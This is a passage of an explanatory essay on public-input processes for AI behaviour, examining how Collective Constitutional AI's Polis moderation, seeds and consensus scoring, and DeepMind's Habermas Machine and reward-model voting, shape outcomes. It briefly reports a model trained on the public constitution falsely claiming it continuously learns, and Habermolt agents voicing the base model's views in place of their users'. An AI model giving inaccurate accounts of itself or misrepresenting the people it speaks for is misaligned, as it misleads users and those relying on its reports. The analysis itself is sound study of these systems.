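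The paper presents the high level of agreement as a sign that public input could "transcend partisan divides". Some of that agreement probably comes from the wording, since it's easier to agree on a general rule than on a hard case. Asking people about specific cases would test this explanation. OpenAI's 2025 study asked about cases, using prompts that the company had selected in advance. Disagreements are harder to hide when people judge actual responses, but the operator has more control over the agenda because it chooses the cases.

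## Which statements are admitted to the vote

CCAI let participants propose rules, but the operators decided which proposals were put to the vote. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, in which the operator removes or rewords submissions. The operators also wrote 21 seed statements as examples. When Anthropic published the Public constitution, it reported the 1,127 but not the 275 or the 21, so a reader could easily assume that the 75 principles condense everything participants wrote.

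### What the moderators removed

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, which kept Anthropic out of individual decisions, but the two had chosen the criteria together in advance. Huang and colleagues explain in their blog post that the project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, poorly formatted, technically infeasible, or about the product's capabilities rather than values. After the vote, three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. The paper describes no such check on moderation, which removed far more statements.

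Few people would object to removing nonsense statements. The team drew on existing guidelines for Polis, including *Moderation*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind the platform. *Moderation* points out that in a large conversation, thousands of people might each waste a vote on a line of random letters.

For duplicates, the guide recommends keeping the first version of an idea and rejecting later ones, and the seeds always come first. If a participant wrote that the AI shouldn't be aggressive, a moderator following this advice would reject the statement because a seed already covered it. Votes for the idea would then go to the seed, and the results wouldn't show that a member of the public had the same idea. CCAI's moderators didn't apply the advice strictly. They kept "AI should help the human as much as they possibly can" alongside a seed about being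 as helpful as possible.

Huang and colleagues don't say how many statements fell under each criterion. According to the Computational Democracy Project, Polis's data export marks each statement as allowed, rejected or unmoderated but has no column for the reason. The export does include the rejected text, so a few people could independently classify CCAI's roughly 850 removed statements. Without such a classification, it's hard to know whether the moderators mostly removed spam or mostly decided what the public could vote on.

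*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyzed 119 Polis conversations from many countries and organizers. Across 112 of them, moderators approved about 38% of participants' statements, so CCAI's figure of about a quarter is low but not extraordinary. Statements that moderators rejected after at least ten people had voted on them had drawn 9 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements, mainly because more people had passed on them, with no clear increase in disagreement. Moderators seem to have been removing statements that participants found uninteresting or confusing, rather than ones they opposed. However, this comparison covers only about 1,200 of some 17,000 rejected statements. Moderators removed most of the others before enough people had seen them to tell.

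### When an idea can't be built

Huang and colleagues give several examples of statements they removed for reasons other than nonsense or repetition:

- "The AI should report illegal activity"
- "The AI should be up to date with all current events"
- a statement beginning "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record"

They rejected the first statement because the model couldn't report anything to anyone, and the second because a constitution can't supply a model with news. Both reasons were correct. A principle about access to a database gives the grader model no basis for choosing between two responses.

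A company could build a chatbot that reports crimes, and whether it should is a serious question about privacy and policing. A company can also decide whether people with criminal records may use its product. By removing the statements on these subjects before the vote, the operators decided that the public would have no say on them, at least in this process. They also lost the chance to learn what participants thought, and participants might well have rejected the proposed ban on people with criminal records.

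Technical limits also change. Many chatbots can now search the web, so whether to keep them up to date has become a design choice that the public could reasonably discuss.

The operators had a practical reason to be strict, since each participant would vote on only a few dozen statements. Admitting an infeasible idea can also do harm. One admitted principle favors responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the model trained on the Public constitution whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution answered, more accurately, that its training had fixed its knowledge.

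The moderators also applied the criterion unevenly. They admitted "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister", and participants voted both down. Participants could have voted down other impractical proposals in the same way. Any that passed could have gone on a separate list of requests for Anthropic to answer, instead of in the constitution.

### Rewording and the limits of a short statement

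The moderators reworded statements where they could instead of deleting them. They changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." The change made it a proper sentence but also narrowed it, because the original would have covered a chatbot that helps someone harass a third person. The final principle uses the narrower version.

On standard Polis, an operator can't edit a participant's statement and can only fix it by rejecting it and entering a new version as a seed. The export doesn't link the two. Gelauff compared the seeds that operators added during a conversation with the statements participants had written. Nearly 10% of these seeds closely matched an earlier participant statement, while 0.2% matched a later one. Some of the matches may be coincidences, but the difference suggests that operators often reintroduce participants' ideas in their own words.

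Polis limits statements to 140 characters and allows no replies, which excludes some opinions before a moderator sees them. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) criticizes the platform for treating votes on such isolated sentences as public opinion. She describes a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial, partly because the association's leader saw no connection between the statements the software had identified as consensus.

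Statements are best kept short because a vote on a statement that contains two ideas is hard to interpret. The Polis guide tells moderators to split such statements up. CCAI's operators broke this rule with a seed statement that the AI should respect rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. A participant who doubted one of the four could only accept them all, reject them all or pass.

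### What each participant sees

CCAI's participants had to cast 30 votes before submitting a statement, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. Huang and colleagues added this rule to Polis and found it helped reduce duplicates and nonsense. It also meant that everyone who wrote a statement had just read a few dozen others, and that the first writers had read all 21 seeds.

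The minimum-vote rule prevents people who leave early from proposing statements. In Gelauff's data, the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session, and few came back for a second, so a threshold of 30 would have kept more than half from proposing anything. The rule probably excluded a smaller share in CCAI, where the vote total implies an average of about 38 votes per person (the paper gives 34).

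With 275 statements in play, most participants saw only a fraction of them, and the software chose which. Polis draws the next statement at random, but gives some a much better chance than others. Gelauff worked out the formula from the source code:

priority = [(1 − p) × a × (E + 1) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of responses so far, a is roughly the share who agreed and p is roughly the share who passed. To avoid extreme early values, Polis adds 1 to the number of agreements, 1 to the number of passes and 2 to the total in each share, so both a and p start at one half. E is higher for statements that separate the opinion groups. The last term is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9 and shrinks as responses arrive.

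The table applies the formula to four statements, with E set to zero for each.

| Responses so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| Five people agreed | 13.5 |
| Five people disagreed | 0.37 |
| Five people passed | 0.01 |

A new statement is nearly 500 times as likely to be shown next as one that its first five readers all passed on. Those five may have had no opinion. For instance, a proposal about screen readers might rarely be shown again because the first people to see it didn't need one. This won't necessarily happen, and the Public constitution does include a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities.

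Disagreement also lowers a statement's chances of appearing. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted is 121 times as likely to appear as one that everyone rejected, if the two separate the groups equally. This suits an operator looking for agreement, since further votes on a statement with little chance of acceptance are mostly wasted. It is less suitable for mapping disagreement, although the E term partly compensates.

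The formula affects how many votes each statement receives, and therefore the reliability of the percentage of readers who agree with it, though it doesn't directly change that percentage. It also affects what people read before they write their own statements.

This was the standard formula in 2023, when CCAI ran. From March 2025 until July 2026, a bug gave every statement an equal chance. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment, since comparing conversations from that period with earlier ones could show how much the routing matters.

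### Where the 21 seeds ended up

Huang and colleagues published the seeds, the merged statements and both constitutions in their appendices, so readers can trace what happened to each seed. Nine seeds reappear in the Public constitution, either nearly word for word or as part of a merged principle.

| Seed, shortened | Origin | Principle in the Public constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | New | 31 |
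| Don't say racist or sexist things | New | 60 |
| Don't be threatening or aggressive | Anthropic's constitution | 20 |
| Don't harm the user or anyone else | New | 57 |
| Act on values of universal human equality | Anthropic's constitution | 65 |
| Respect rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | Anthropic's constitution | 40 |
| Don't endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Anthropic's constitution | 25 |
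| Don't threaten humanity | Anthropic's constitution | 24 |
| Give information only when very confident of it | New | 68 |
| Balance both sides on political issues | New | None |
| Don't appear to give official professional advice | New | None |
| Don't act as if you have a human identity | New | None |
| Be obedient to the user | New | None |
| Never endorse conspiracy theories | Anthropic's constitution, controversial | None |
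| Respect non-Western perspectives | Anthropic's constitution, controversial | None |
| Prioritize marginalized communities | New, controversial | None |
| Correct historical injustices and biases | New, controversial | None |
| Protect free speech, even if offensive | New, controversial | None |
| Put the common good above individual rights | New, controversial | None |
| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | New, controversial | None |
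| Support democracy | New, controversial | None |

The operators themselves labeled eight seeds "potentially controversial" when trying to cover a range of views. None of the eight got through.

Seven seeds drew on Anthropic's constitution, and five of these became principles in the Public constitution. One of the five, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", matches Anthropic's principle word for word. The operators had turned Anthropic's principle into a seed, participants approved it, and the operators turned it back into a principle. Huang and colleagues describe the Public constitution as largely "self-generated", apart from a principle that echoes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but they should have excepted these five as well. The five are only 7% of the 75 principles, so they explain little of the overlap between the two constitutions, which the researchers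 estimate at about half the concepts.

Both the blog post and the paper also present two of the failed seeds as examples of "conflicting public statements" that lacked support across the opinion groups. Participants did disagree about these statements, but the operators had written them. One puts the common good above individual rights, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

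### Did the seeds shape the result?

Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because there were eventually 275 statements and only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds than other statements.

CCAI had 21 seed statements, close to the median of 23 in Gelauff's data, but they made up only about 2% of everything submitted, compared with a median of 17.6%. Someone who joined late and saw 38 of the 275 admitted statements at random would have seen about three seeds. The seeds had no obvious advantage in the vote. Nine of the 21 (43%) passed the cutoff for consensus, compared with slightly under half of all admitted statements. In other Polis conversations, seeds tend to do worse than participants' statements, with 70% winning majority agreement compared with 84%.

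The argument about the first few voters has two weaknesses. Under the routing formula, a seed that early voters liked would keep appearing. After 100 votes, a statement with 90% agreement is about three times as likely to be shown as one with 50%, if they have the same number of passes and separate the groups equally. The first few voters also wrote some of the statements that later participants read, so a seed could influence people who never saw it.

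Huang and colleagues' own pilots show that seeds affect what people write. Without them, participants were confused and made proposals outside the scope of the exercise. The seeds may have taught people the format without influencing the content, but this is hard to confirm from the texts. For example, the seed about balancing "both sides" on political issues failed, while a participant's request for "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum" went into the constitution. The participant may have been improving on the seed or may never have seen it.

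A seed's survival doesn't prove that it had influence, because people might have proposed the same thing anyway. This seems likely for helpfulness, since a participant wrote a very similar statement. It is less clear for three of the seeds from Anthropic's constitution, on threats, human rights and torture, because the operators merged no participant's statement with any of them. Few people asked to pick rules for a chatbot would think of torture first. But moderators may have rejected participants' versions as duplicates, and the removed statements would show whether they did.

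A proper test would randomly assign new participants to separate conversations, some starting with CCAI's 21 seed statements and others with 21 different ones in the same format. Moderators would judge submissions without knowing which conversation they came from. Each set of seeds would need several conversations, because two that start identically can still end up different by chance. If constitutions from different seeds were as similar as those from the same seeds, the operators' claim would be well supported.

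Existing data may allow an easier test, since Polis records when each person voted on each statement. A researcher could take people who joined at about the same time and compare those who had voted on a particular seed statement before writing their own statements with those who hadn't. If the first group more often wrote something similar to the seed, it probably influenced them. The comparison should include rejected statements, because moderators would have removed the closest copies.

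### Speech recognition as a filter

Rappler's trouble with transcribing Philippine languages amounted to a filter that nobody had chosen, whereas moderators who remove statements know that they are doing so. The organization held more than a dozen consultations between September and November 2023. In some, a human led the discussion and Whisper transcribed it, while in others participants talked to a ChatGPT-based moderator in a chatroom. Some of Whisper's errors significantly changed the meaning of what participants had said.

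A bad transcript can be worse than a rejection, because it may credit the speaker with an opinion they don't hold, and a person or model that reads only the text has no reason to doubt it. A rejected statement at least stays in the data, where someone can find it and object. The errors also affected the human-led discussions, which participants found more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy than the AI-led ones. An operator could reduce the problem by having a fluent speaker check each transcript against the recording, or by reading the key statements back to the people who made them before anyone summarizes or votes on them.

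## Who trains the models that write and rank statements

On Polis, participants write the statements and vote on them. In the Habermas Machine, one language model writes the statements and another predicts how each participant would rank them. Google DeepMind trained both models. Participants vote only on a short list that the system has chosen using those predicted rankings.

### From private opinions to a short list

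A round begins when each member of the group spends five minutes writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Tessler and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. The generative model takes the question and everyone's opinions and writes 16 draft statements.
2. The personalized reward model scores every draft for each member, which gives a predicted ranking for each of them.
3. Software treats the predicted rankings as ballots, counts them by the Schulze method (a form of ranked-choice voting) and keeps the winner.
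4. The system repeats the first three steps to produce several winners.
5. Participants rank these winners, and the same counting method selects one.
6. Each participant writes a critique of the selected statement. The machine uses the opinions, the critiques and the statement itself to produce a new set of winners, which participants rank again.
7. Participants choose between the selected statements from the two rounds.

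The number of drafts is adjustable, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives 32 as an example. According to the forum post *Habermas Machine*, which summarizes the supplement to the *Science* article, participants see four winners. The system therefore writes 64 drafts in each round, and nobody in the group reads the other 60. For a group of five, the reward model produces 320 scores, and each participant ranks four statements.

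Revel and Pénigaud describe the short list as the top four drafts from one simulated election, but in Tessler and colleagues' account, each statement on the list won its own election. The participants may therefore be choosing among four versions of what the model predicts the group will like best. A draft that two members would love and three would dislike is unlikely to make the list. An operator who wanted a more varied list could reserve one place for the draft with the highest predicted support among the least satisfied members.

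### What DeepMind trained the models to do

Both models are versions of Chinchilla. The one that writes has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the one that predicts rankings has 1.4 billion.

DeepMind fine-tuned the writing model on its own highly rated statements from sessions with members of the public. Tessler and colleagues report 2,473 participants in 578 groups, while the developers' later essay reports 2,110 participants. *Habermas Machine* describes three rounds of this process, each with new participants and about 5,000 training examples with an average quality rating above 5 out of 7.

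DeepMind could instead have asked expert mediators to write example statements. Bakker and colleagues considered this for the 2022 prototype but pointed to earlier research on summarization, in which models trained on human-written examples also learned to imitate the poor ones. The machine's style therefore comes from Chinchilla's output and the preferences of crowdsourced participants.

Participants rated the quality of statements separately from their agreement with them. When choosing examples for the prototype's writing model, Bakker and colleagues ignored the agreement ratings so that its drafts would keep taking different positions and the reward model would have a range to choose from. But they warned that people might give high quality ratings to statements they agreed with, and that confident or authoritative writers might have more influence on the result.

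To train the reward model, DeepMind split each participant's ranking into comparisons between pairs, six for a ranking of four statements, and fitted a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to them:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores the reward model gives the two statements for that person. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of preferring either statement, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the model so that its scores fit people's actual choices. DeepMind also trained it to predict whether a statement would get a high or low quality rating.

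DeepMind uses one reward model for all participants, so the word "personalized" can mislead. Revel and Pénigaud write incorrectly that it trains a separate model for each participant, using rankings the person supplied beforehand. The model's only information about a participant is the paragraph they wrote, 65 words long on average, and later their critique. It predicts the rest from patterns in how other UK adults ranked statements in 2023. If someone forgets to mention that they care about cost, for example, the model can only estimate this from the rankings of people who wrote similar paragraphs.

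The reward model may also have learned preferences that have little to do with content. Tessler and colleagues found that a statement's length affected how participants ranked it, so a model trained on those rankings could learn to favor longer drafts.

### What the drafts leave out and what they add

According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the system had no mechanism to make its drafts diverse, apart from a check that the model didn't produce exactly the same one twice. Sixteen drafts could therefore be 16 wordings of one compromise. The Schulze method prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, but a simulated election can't choose a position that is missing from the drafts.

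The developers think the drafts should, on average, reflect the balance of opinion in the group, while individual drafts lean toward different sides. They suggest measuring this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software can use them to place each draft on a line between "yes" and "no" answers to the question. If three members said yes, two said no and all 16 drafts fell on the "yes" side, the operator could ask for more drafts before holding the election. The developers acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, because a good compromise may be a new idea that doesn't fit on the line.

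The writing model can also contribute its own ideas. *Habermas Machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement mostly opposed the policy. The statement also proposed that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout, an idea no participant had suggested. A human mediator might have made the same proposal, and the group was free to reject it. But someone who reads the statement would assume the idea came from the group.

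Bakker and colleagues tested whether the drafts depend on the particular group's opinions, since agreeable text that would suit almost anyone could also win approval. They generated some statements after silently leaving out one or two members' opinions. Those members agreed with the result less than the others did, by an average of 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about the same. The opinions therefore made a difference, but a modest one. Excluded members often shared views with someone whose opinion was included, which may have narrowed the gap, and part of the statements' appeal may not depend on who is in the group.

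### How one wrong prediction changes the result

Consider the three people from the earlier example about speed limits. The first wanted some of the lower limits reduced, the second wanted lower limits generally, and the third was mostly content. Suppose the writing model produces four drafts:

- **A:** Keep the current limits and enforce them more strictly.
- **B:** Lower the limits in built-up areas and leave the rest alone.
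- **C:** Keep the current limits and teach drivers about pollution.
- **D:** Lower all the limits.

The rankings below are invented. The reward model predicts two people's rankings correctly and makes one mistake about the first person, whose opinion began with the claim that the higher limits "need no change".

| Person | Ranking they would give | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | B, A, C, D | A, B, C, D |
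| Second | D, B, A, C | D, B, A, C |
| Third | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

If the three people had voted themselves, B would have won, beating A and D by two votes to one and C by three to none. In the predicted vote, A beats B by two to one and also beats C and D, so A wins the simulated election and B is eliminated.

The first person never learns that B existed. They can rank A against the other shortlisted drafts, and a draft like B might win one of the other three simulated elections. They can also ask for lower limits in built-up areas in their critique, which the machine uses in the next round to write drafts and predict rankings. So participants can correct a mistake, but only if they notice that something is missing.

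Tessler and colleagues don't give the reward model's overall accuracy in the main text of their article. As a rough guide, Revel and Pénigaud report 75 to 80% accuracy for Remesh, a platform that predicts how participants would have voted on statements they didn't see. If a reward model predicted each person's choice between two drafts correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, its chance of identifying the draft that most people in a group of five prefer would depend on how divided the group is.

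| True split between two drafts | Chance that the predicted majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 90% |
| 4–1 | 79% |
| 3–2 | 62% |

The predictions are least reliable for closely divided groups, which probably need a mediator most. But a mistake does less harm in those groups, because two of the five members preferred the draft that won. Errors in the same direction would be worse, because adding more people to the group wouldn't cancel them out. This would happen if, for instance, the model overestimated how much everyone liked long drafts.

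Prediction errors may also affect some people more than others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* compares a poor prediction to a confusing ballot that makes it harder for some voters to record what they want. The developers cite research suggesting that language models may be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or another language. People who struggle to put their views into words face a similar problem. If the model's predictions for one member are no better than chance, that person effectively casts a random vote in the simulated election, even though the voting rule counts all votes equally.

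### Which part matters most

Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election, meaning the reward model together with the counting rule, contributes most. They based this finding on data from 1,692 participants in 349 groups.

This result is somewhat reassuring about the 60 unseen drafts. Participants tended to endorse the drafts chosen by the election more strongly than unselected ones, so the predicted votes must carry information about what people want. But the result is an average, and the election could still fail particular groups or people.

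In the 2022 prototype, by contrast, Bakker and colleagues found that fine-tuning the writing model improved agreement much more than selecting the best of 16 drafts did. In their statistical model, the coefficient was 0.40 for moving from a prompted model to a fine-tuned one and 0.12 for adding selection. The later system used a different counting rule and a reward model trained on data from more people, which may explain why selection became more important. Selection may not always be the most important part of such a tool.

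In the session on compulsory voting, the group compared statements from four versions of the machine. The full version won the first round. After the critiques, a version with fine-tuning but no simulated election won. By then the revised statements were all very similar and one of the five participants had stopped taking part, so the session only illustrates how little can separate the versions in a single group.

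The critique round also improved the statements. In three sets of experiments, participants preferred the revised winner to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which 245 people all wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, only some of which took the critiques into account. The groups ranked those statements higher. This is good evidence that the machine uses the critiques, which makes them the participants' strongest influence on the drafts after their original opinions.

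### Do newer models still need this training?

DeepMind compared its small reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that the team prompted but didn't fine-tune. The reward model predicted people's rankings better, which the developers attribute to having trained it on human preferences for exactly this task.

*Habermas Machine* describes two ways in which the team obtained rankings from Gemini after giving it the question and a person's opinion. They either measured the probability Gemini assigned to each statement's wording, which the post calls "a pretty strange method", or asked it to rank the statements. With both methods, Gemini did better than chance but clearly worse than the reward model. The test measured how well Gemini predicted preferences, so it doesn't show that people would have disliked statements written by Gemini.

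DeepMind's 2024 result is about one model, and other research gives a reason not to generalize from it. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) tested ways of adapting a model's writing to individual users, and compared the output with text the users had written. For a model with 7 billion parameters, putting examples in the prompt worked better than any method based on a reward model. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points led to output of almost identical quality. This suggests that an operator should test the final statements with people, and not rely on the reward model's accuracy alone. It doesn't overturn DeepMind's result, because imitating one person's text is a different task from finding a statement for five people.

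A more recent system does not use a specially trained reward model. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions without the user. It writes an opinion on their behalf, ranks the available statements and can propose one of its own. Michiel Bakker, who co-led the work on the Habermas Machine, is a co-author. The platform's own agents run on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and users can connect agents based on other models.

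Habermolt relies on predicted votes much more than its predecessor from DeepMind. People in DeepMind's experiments ranked the short list themselves, but a Habermolt discussion can produce a winner without any human voting. When someone adds a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent updates its ranking.

The agents' opinions also often sounded alike. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". On a scale where 1 means two texts point in the same direction, the average similarity between opinions was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. Still, the agents may have been partly expressing the underlying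 model's usual view of the topic instead of their users' views.

Switching to a prompted model also changes who has influence. The operator no longer needs thousands of people's rankings, but it has to choose a model and write the prompt, and it depends on training that a company such as Google carried out for other purposes. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement and had one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic judge which statement would better represent each agent's user. One method was a single request to a language model with an instruction to be specific. It won 26% of its comparisons against the same request without that instruction when OpenAI's model judged, and 87% when Anthropic's did.

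Those figures cover only ten discussions, and no users did any of the judging. But both models received the same opinions and notes, and they still differed on whether people would feel better represented. An operator who replaces people's votes with predicted ones could therefore get a different winner just by changing the prediction model.

### Letting people correct their predicted votes

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, by the developers of the Habermas Machine, proposes several remedies. One is to show participants their predicted votes during the session so they can check and correct them. In the speed-limit example, the first person would see the prediction that they prefer A to B and could reverse the order.

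Few people would want to check 64 predicted scores in each round. The operator could instead show each person only the comparisons where changing their vote would change the winner. One question would then have caught the mistake in the example. This approach would also tell people when their vote was decisive, which could tempt some to misreport their preferences.

Another proposal is for the system to ask a clarifying question, such as "Would you support a lower limit near schools?", when it is uncertain about what someone wants. This would help people who wrote very little. It works only if the model can detect when its reading is uncertain, and a model that misreads an unfamiliar way of writing may assign high confidence to its mistake.

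The developers also suggest changing how the system counts predicted votes. It could weight several possible rankings for each person by likelihood, instead of treating its best guess as a ballot. Other counting methods limit how far a few bad predictions can change the result. The developers acknowledge that these methods can't fully correct a biased reward model, so they also recommend training it on a wider range of people and ways of writing.

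Habermolt offers some evidence on whether people would use a correction feature. Its users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email draws attention to an action that may have misrepresented them. Low and colleagues report that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the platform can't distinguish them from people who never looked.

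Participants in a live session would probably make more corrections, since they are already there and have just written about the topic. A trial could measure this by showing half the groups their predicted votes and comparing the statements each half chooses. It should also include a few random losing drafts among the statements people rank. If participants often preferred those to the predicted winners, the operator would know that the simulated election was discarding statements the group wanted.

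## How votes are counted

Even if every vote is accurate, different counting rules can produce different winners, so the operator influences the result by choosing the rule. The Habermas Machine counts rankings, first predicted rankings and then the participants' own. CCAI counted how many people agreed with each statement.

### Rankings and the Schulze method

The Schulze method compares the drafts two at a time. For each pair, the software counts how many people rank each draft above the other. A draft that beats every other draft wins.

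Sometimes no draft does. Suppose seven people rank three drafts:

- Three people rank them A, B, C.
- Two people rank them B, C, A.
- Two people rank them C, A, B.

A beats B by 5–2, B beats C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3, so the results form a cycle. The method then compares chains of victories, and a chain is only as strong as its weakest victory. A beats C through B with a strength of 5, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 4. A also beats B directly with a strength of 5, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of 4. A therefore wins, and the method in effect sets aside the closest of the three results, C's victory over A.

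Ties are more common in groups of five, the usual size in DeepMind's experiments. If five people rank three drafts, and each draft beats one of the others and loses to the other, at least two of the three victories must be 3–2, and at least two drafts tie for first place. The operator then needs another rule to break the tie.

The method also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three people in a group of five favor a compromise and two favor a flat refusal. The writing model has produced three versions of the compromise, and each of the three supporters has a different favorite. If only first choices counted, the refusal would win with two votes, since each version of the compromise would get one. Under the Schulze method, every version of the compromise beats the refusal by 3–2, so one of them wins.

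*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) calls this property "independence of clones". It applies only to drafts that every voter ranks next to each other. Two similar drafts may not qualify, because a voter might care about a small difference in wording and rank a third draft between them.

### The average member or the least satisfied one

A ranking doesn't record how strongly people feel. Someone who slightly prefers A to B has the same influence as someone who finds B unacceptable. DeepMind's 2022 prototype used predicted agreement scores instead, and Bakker and colleagues combined them with a formula from welfare economics:

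W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the scores of the n group members, and α sets how much the rule favors people with low scores. When α is 0, W is the average score, which is the utilitarian rule. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group. This is the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off person's position as good as possible. The formula doesn't work when α is 1, so W is instead the nth root of the product of the n scores, which is the Bernoulli–Nash rule.

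Suppose five people's predicted scores are 7, 7, 7, 6 and 2 for draft X, and 5 each for draft Y.

| Rule | Draft X | Draft Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (α = 0) | 5.8 | 5.0 | X |
| Bernoulli–Nash (α = 1) | 5.3 | 5.0 | X |
| α = 2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | Y |
| Rawlsian (lowest score) | 2.0 | 5.0 | Y |

Bakker and colleagues tried different rules with real groups and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the agreement of the most dissatisfied member. They did not claim that the choice of rule affected the prototype's behavior. One possible reason for the result is that the prototype's 16 drafts were too similar. The rules can select different drafts only if some drafts please most people and upset a few, as X does. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with more varied drafts.

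DeepMind later switched to rankings. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that the earlier rules assumed, questionably, that one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's. Those rules also let participants gain influence by exaggerating. The developers say an operator could adjust the counting rule, for example to give minorities more weight.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

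CCAI's counting rule depended on opinion groups, which Polis works out from the votes. Its software starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1 and a disagreement as −1. The software then proceeds as follows:

1. It fills each gap in the table with the average vote on that statement.
2. It applies principal component analysis, a method that finds the patterns of voting on which participants differ most. The two strongest patterns become the axes of a map, and each participant becomes a point on it.
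3. It sorts the points with k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centers on the map, assigns each person to the nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. It tries different numbers of groups and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next nearest.

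Polis sorted CCAI's participants into two groups. According to Gelauff, Polis can report only two to five groups, so it will divide even a public that is nearly unanimous. The groups needn't match any social division such as party or age. On Remesh, by contrast, the operator usually defines the groups in advance, for example as Israelis and Palestinians.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no single right way to find groups. It describes k-means as an old, simple method that can detect only a limited range of patterns but is predictable and easy to interpret.

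Most of CCAI's table was gaps. Participants cast only about 14% of the roughly 275,000 possible votes, and averages filled the rest.

### Group-aware consensus

Once it has the groups, Polis gives each statement a group-aware consensus (GAC) score. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member would agree, and then multiplies these estimates together:

GAC = (A₁ + 1)/(R₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(R₂ + 2) × …

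A₁ is the number of people in the first group who agreed, and R₁ is the number who responded. There is one such fraction for each group. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme estimates when there are few votes. They lower a score near CCAI's cutoff by less than 0.02 if each group has cast 70 votes, so the examples below leave them out.

R includes people who pass, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement. For example, a statement about screen readers could fail because many people had no opinion on it, even if nobody objected.

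With two groups, the score ranges from 0 to 1, and a statement needed about 0.723 to enter the Public constitution. The table compares two invented statements when one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%.

| | Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | GAC | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 70% | 0.665 (fails) | 90% |
| Second statement | 86% | 85% | 0.731 (passes) | 86% |

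The first statement fails by design, even though it has more supporters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses another name for the same score, explains that the rule is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority" by letting even one small, united group block a statement. In CCAI, a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in each group to pass. In the example, 28% of the smaller group, less than 6% of all participants, could therefore block any statement.

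Anthropic's team multiplied the two groups' agreement rates, so strong support in one group could make up for weaker support in the other. Agreement of 99% and 74% gives 0.733 and passes, while 84% in both groups gives 0.706 and fails. Remesh uses the lower of the two rates, so it would rank the statement with 84% in both groups higher. Anthropic's blog post says that the team kept statements that passed "a threshold of consensus within both groups", which a reader could take to mean that each group had to reach the threshold separately.

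Group size doesn't enter the formula. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can have a surprising effect when the total number of supporters is fixed. In its example, 60 of 100 people support a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members.

| Supporters in group of 70 | Supporters in group of 30 | GAC | Lower agreement rate (Remesh) |
|---|---|---|---|
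| 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

GAC is higher for the second statement, although most of the larger group doesn't support it. Multiplying the rates favors equal *numbers* of supporters from each group, whereas Remesh's rule favors equal *rates*. In practice the two rules may seldom disagree this much. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the product and the lower rate tracked each other closely in four Polis datasets with two groups each.

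The number of groups can matter more. If the software had found a third group and 86% of it agreed with the second statement in the first table, the score would have fallen from 0.731 to 0.629, below the cutoff, without anyone changing their vote. To reach a fixed cutoff of 0.723, a statement with equal support in every group needs about 85% agreement if there are two groups, and about 94% if there are five. CCAI didn't fix its cutoff in advance, so a third group would probably have lowered it, but could still have changed which statements ranked highest.

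### Where the 0.723 came from

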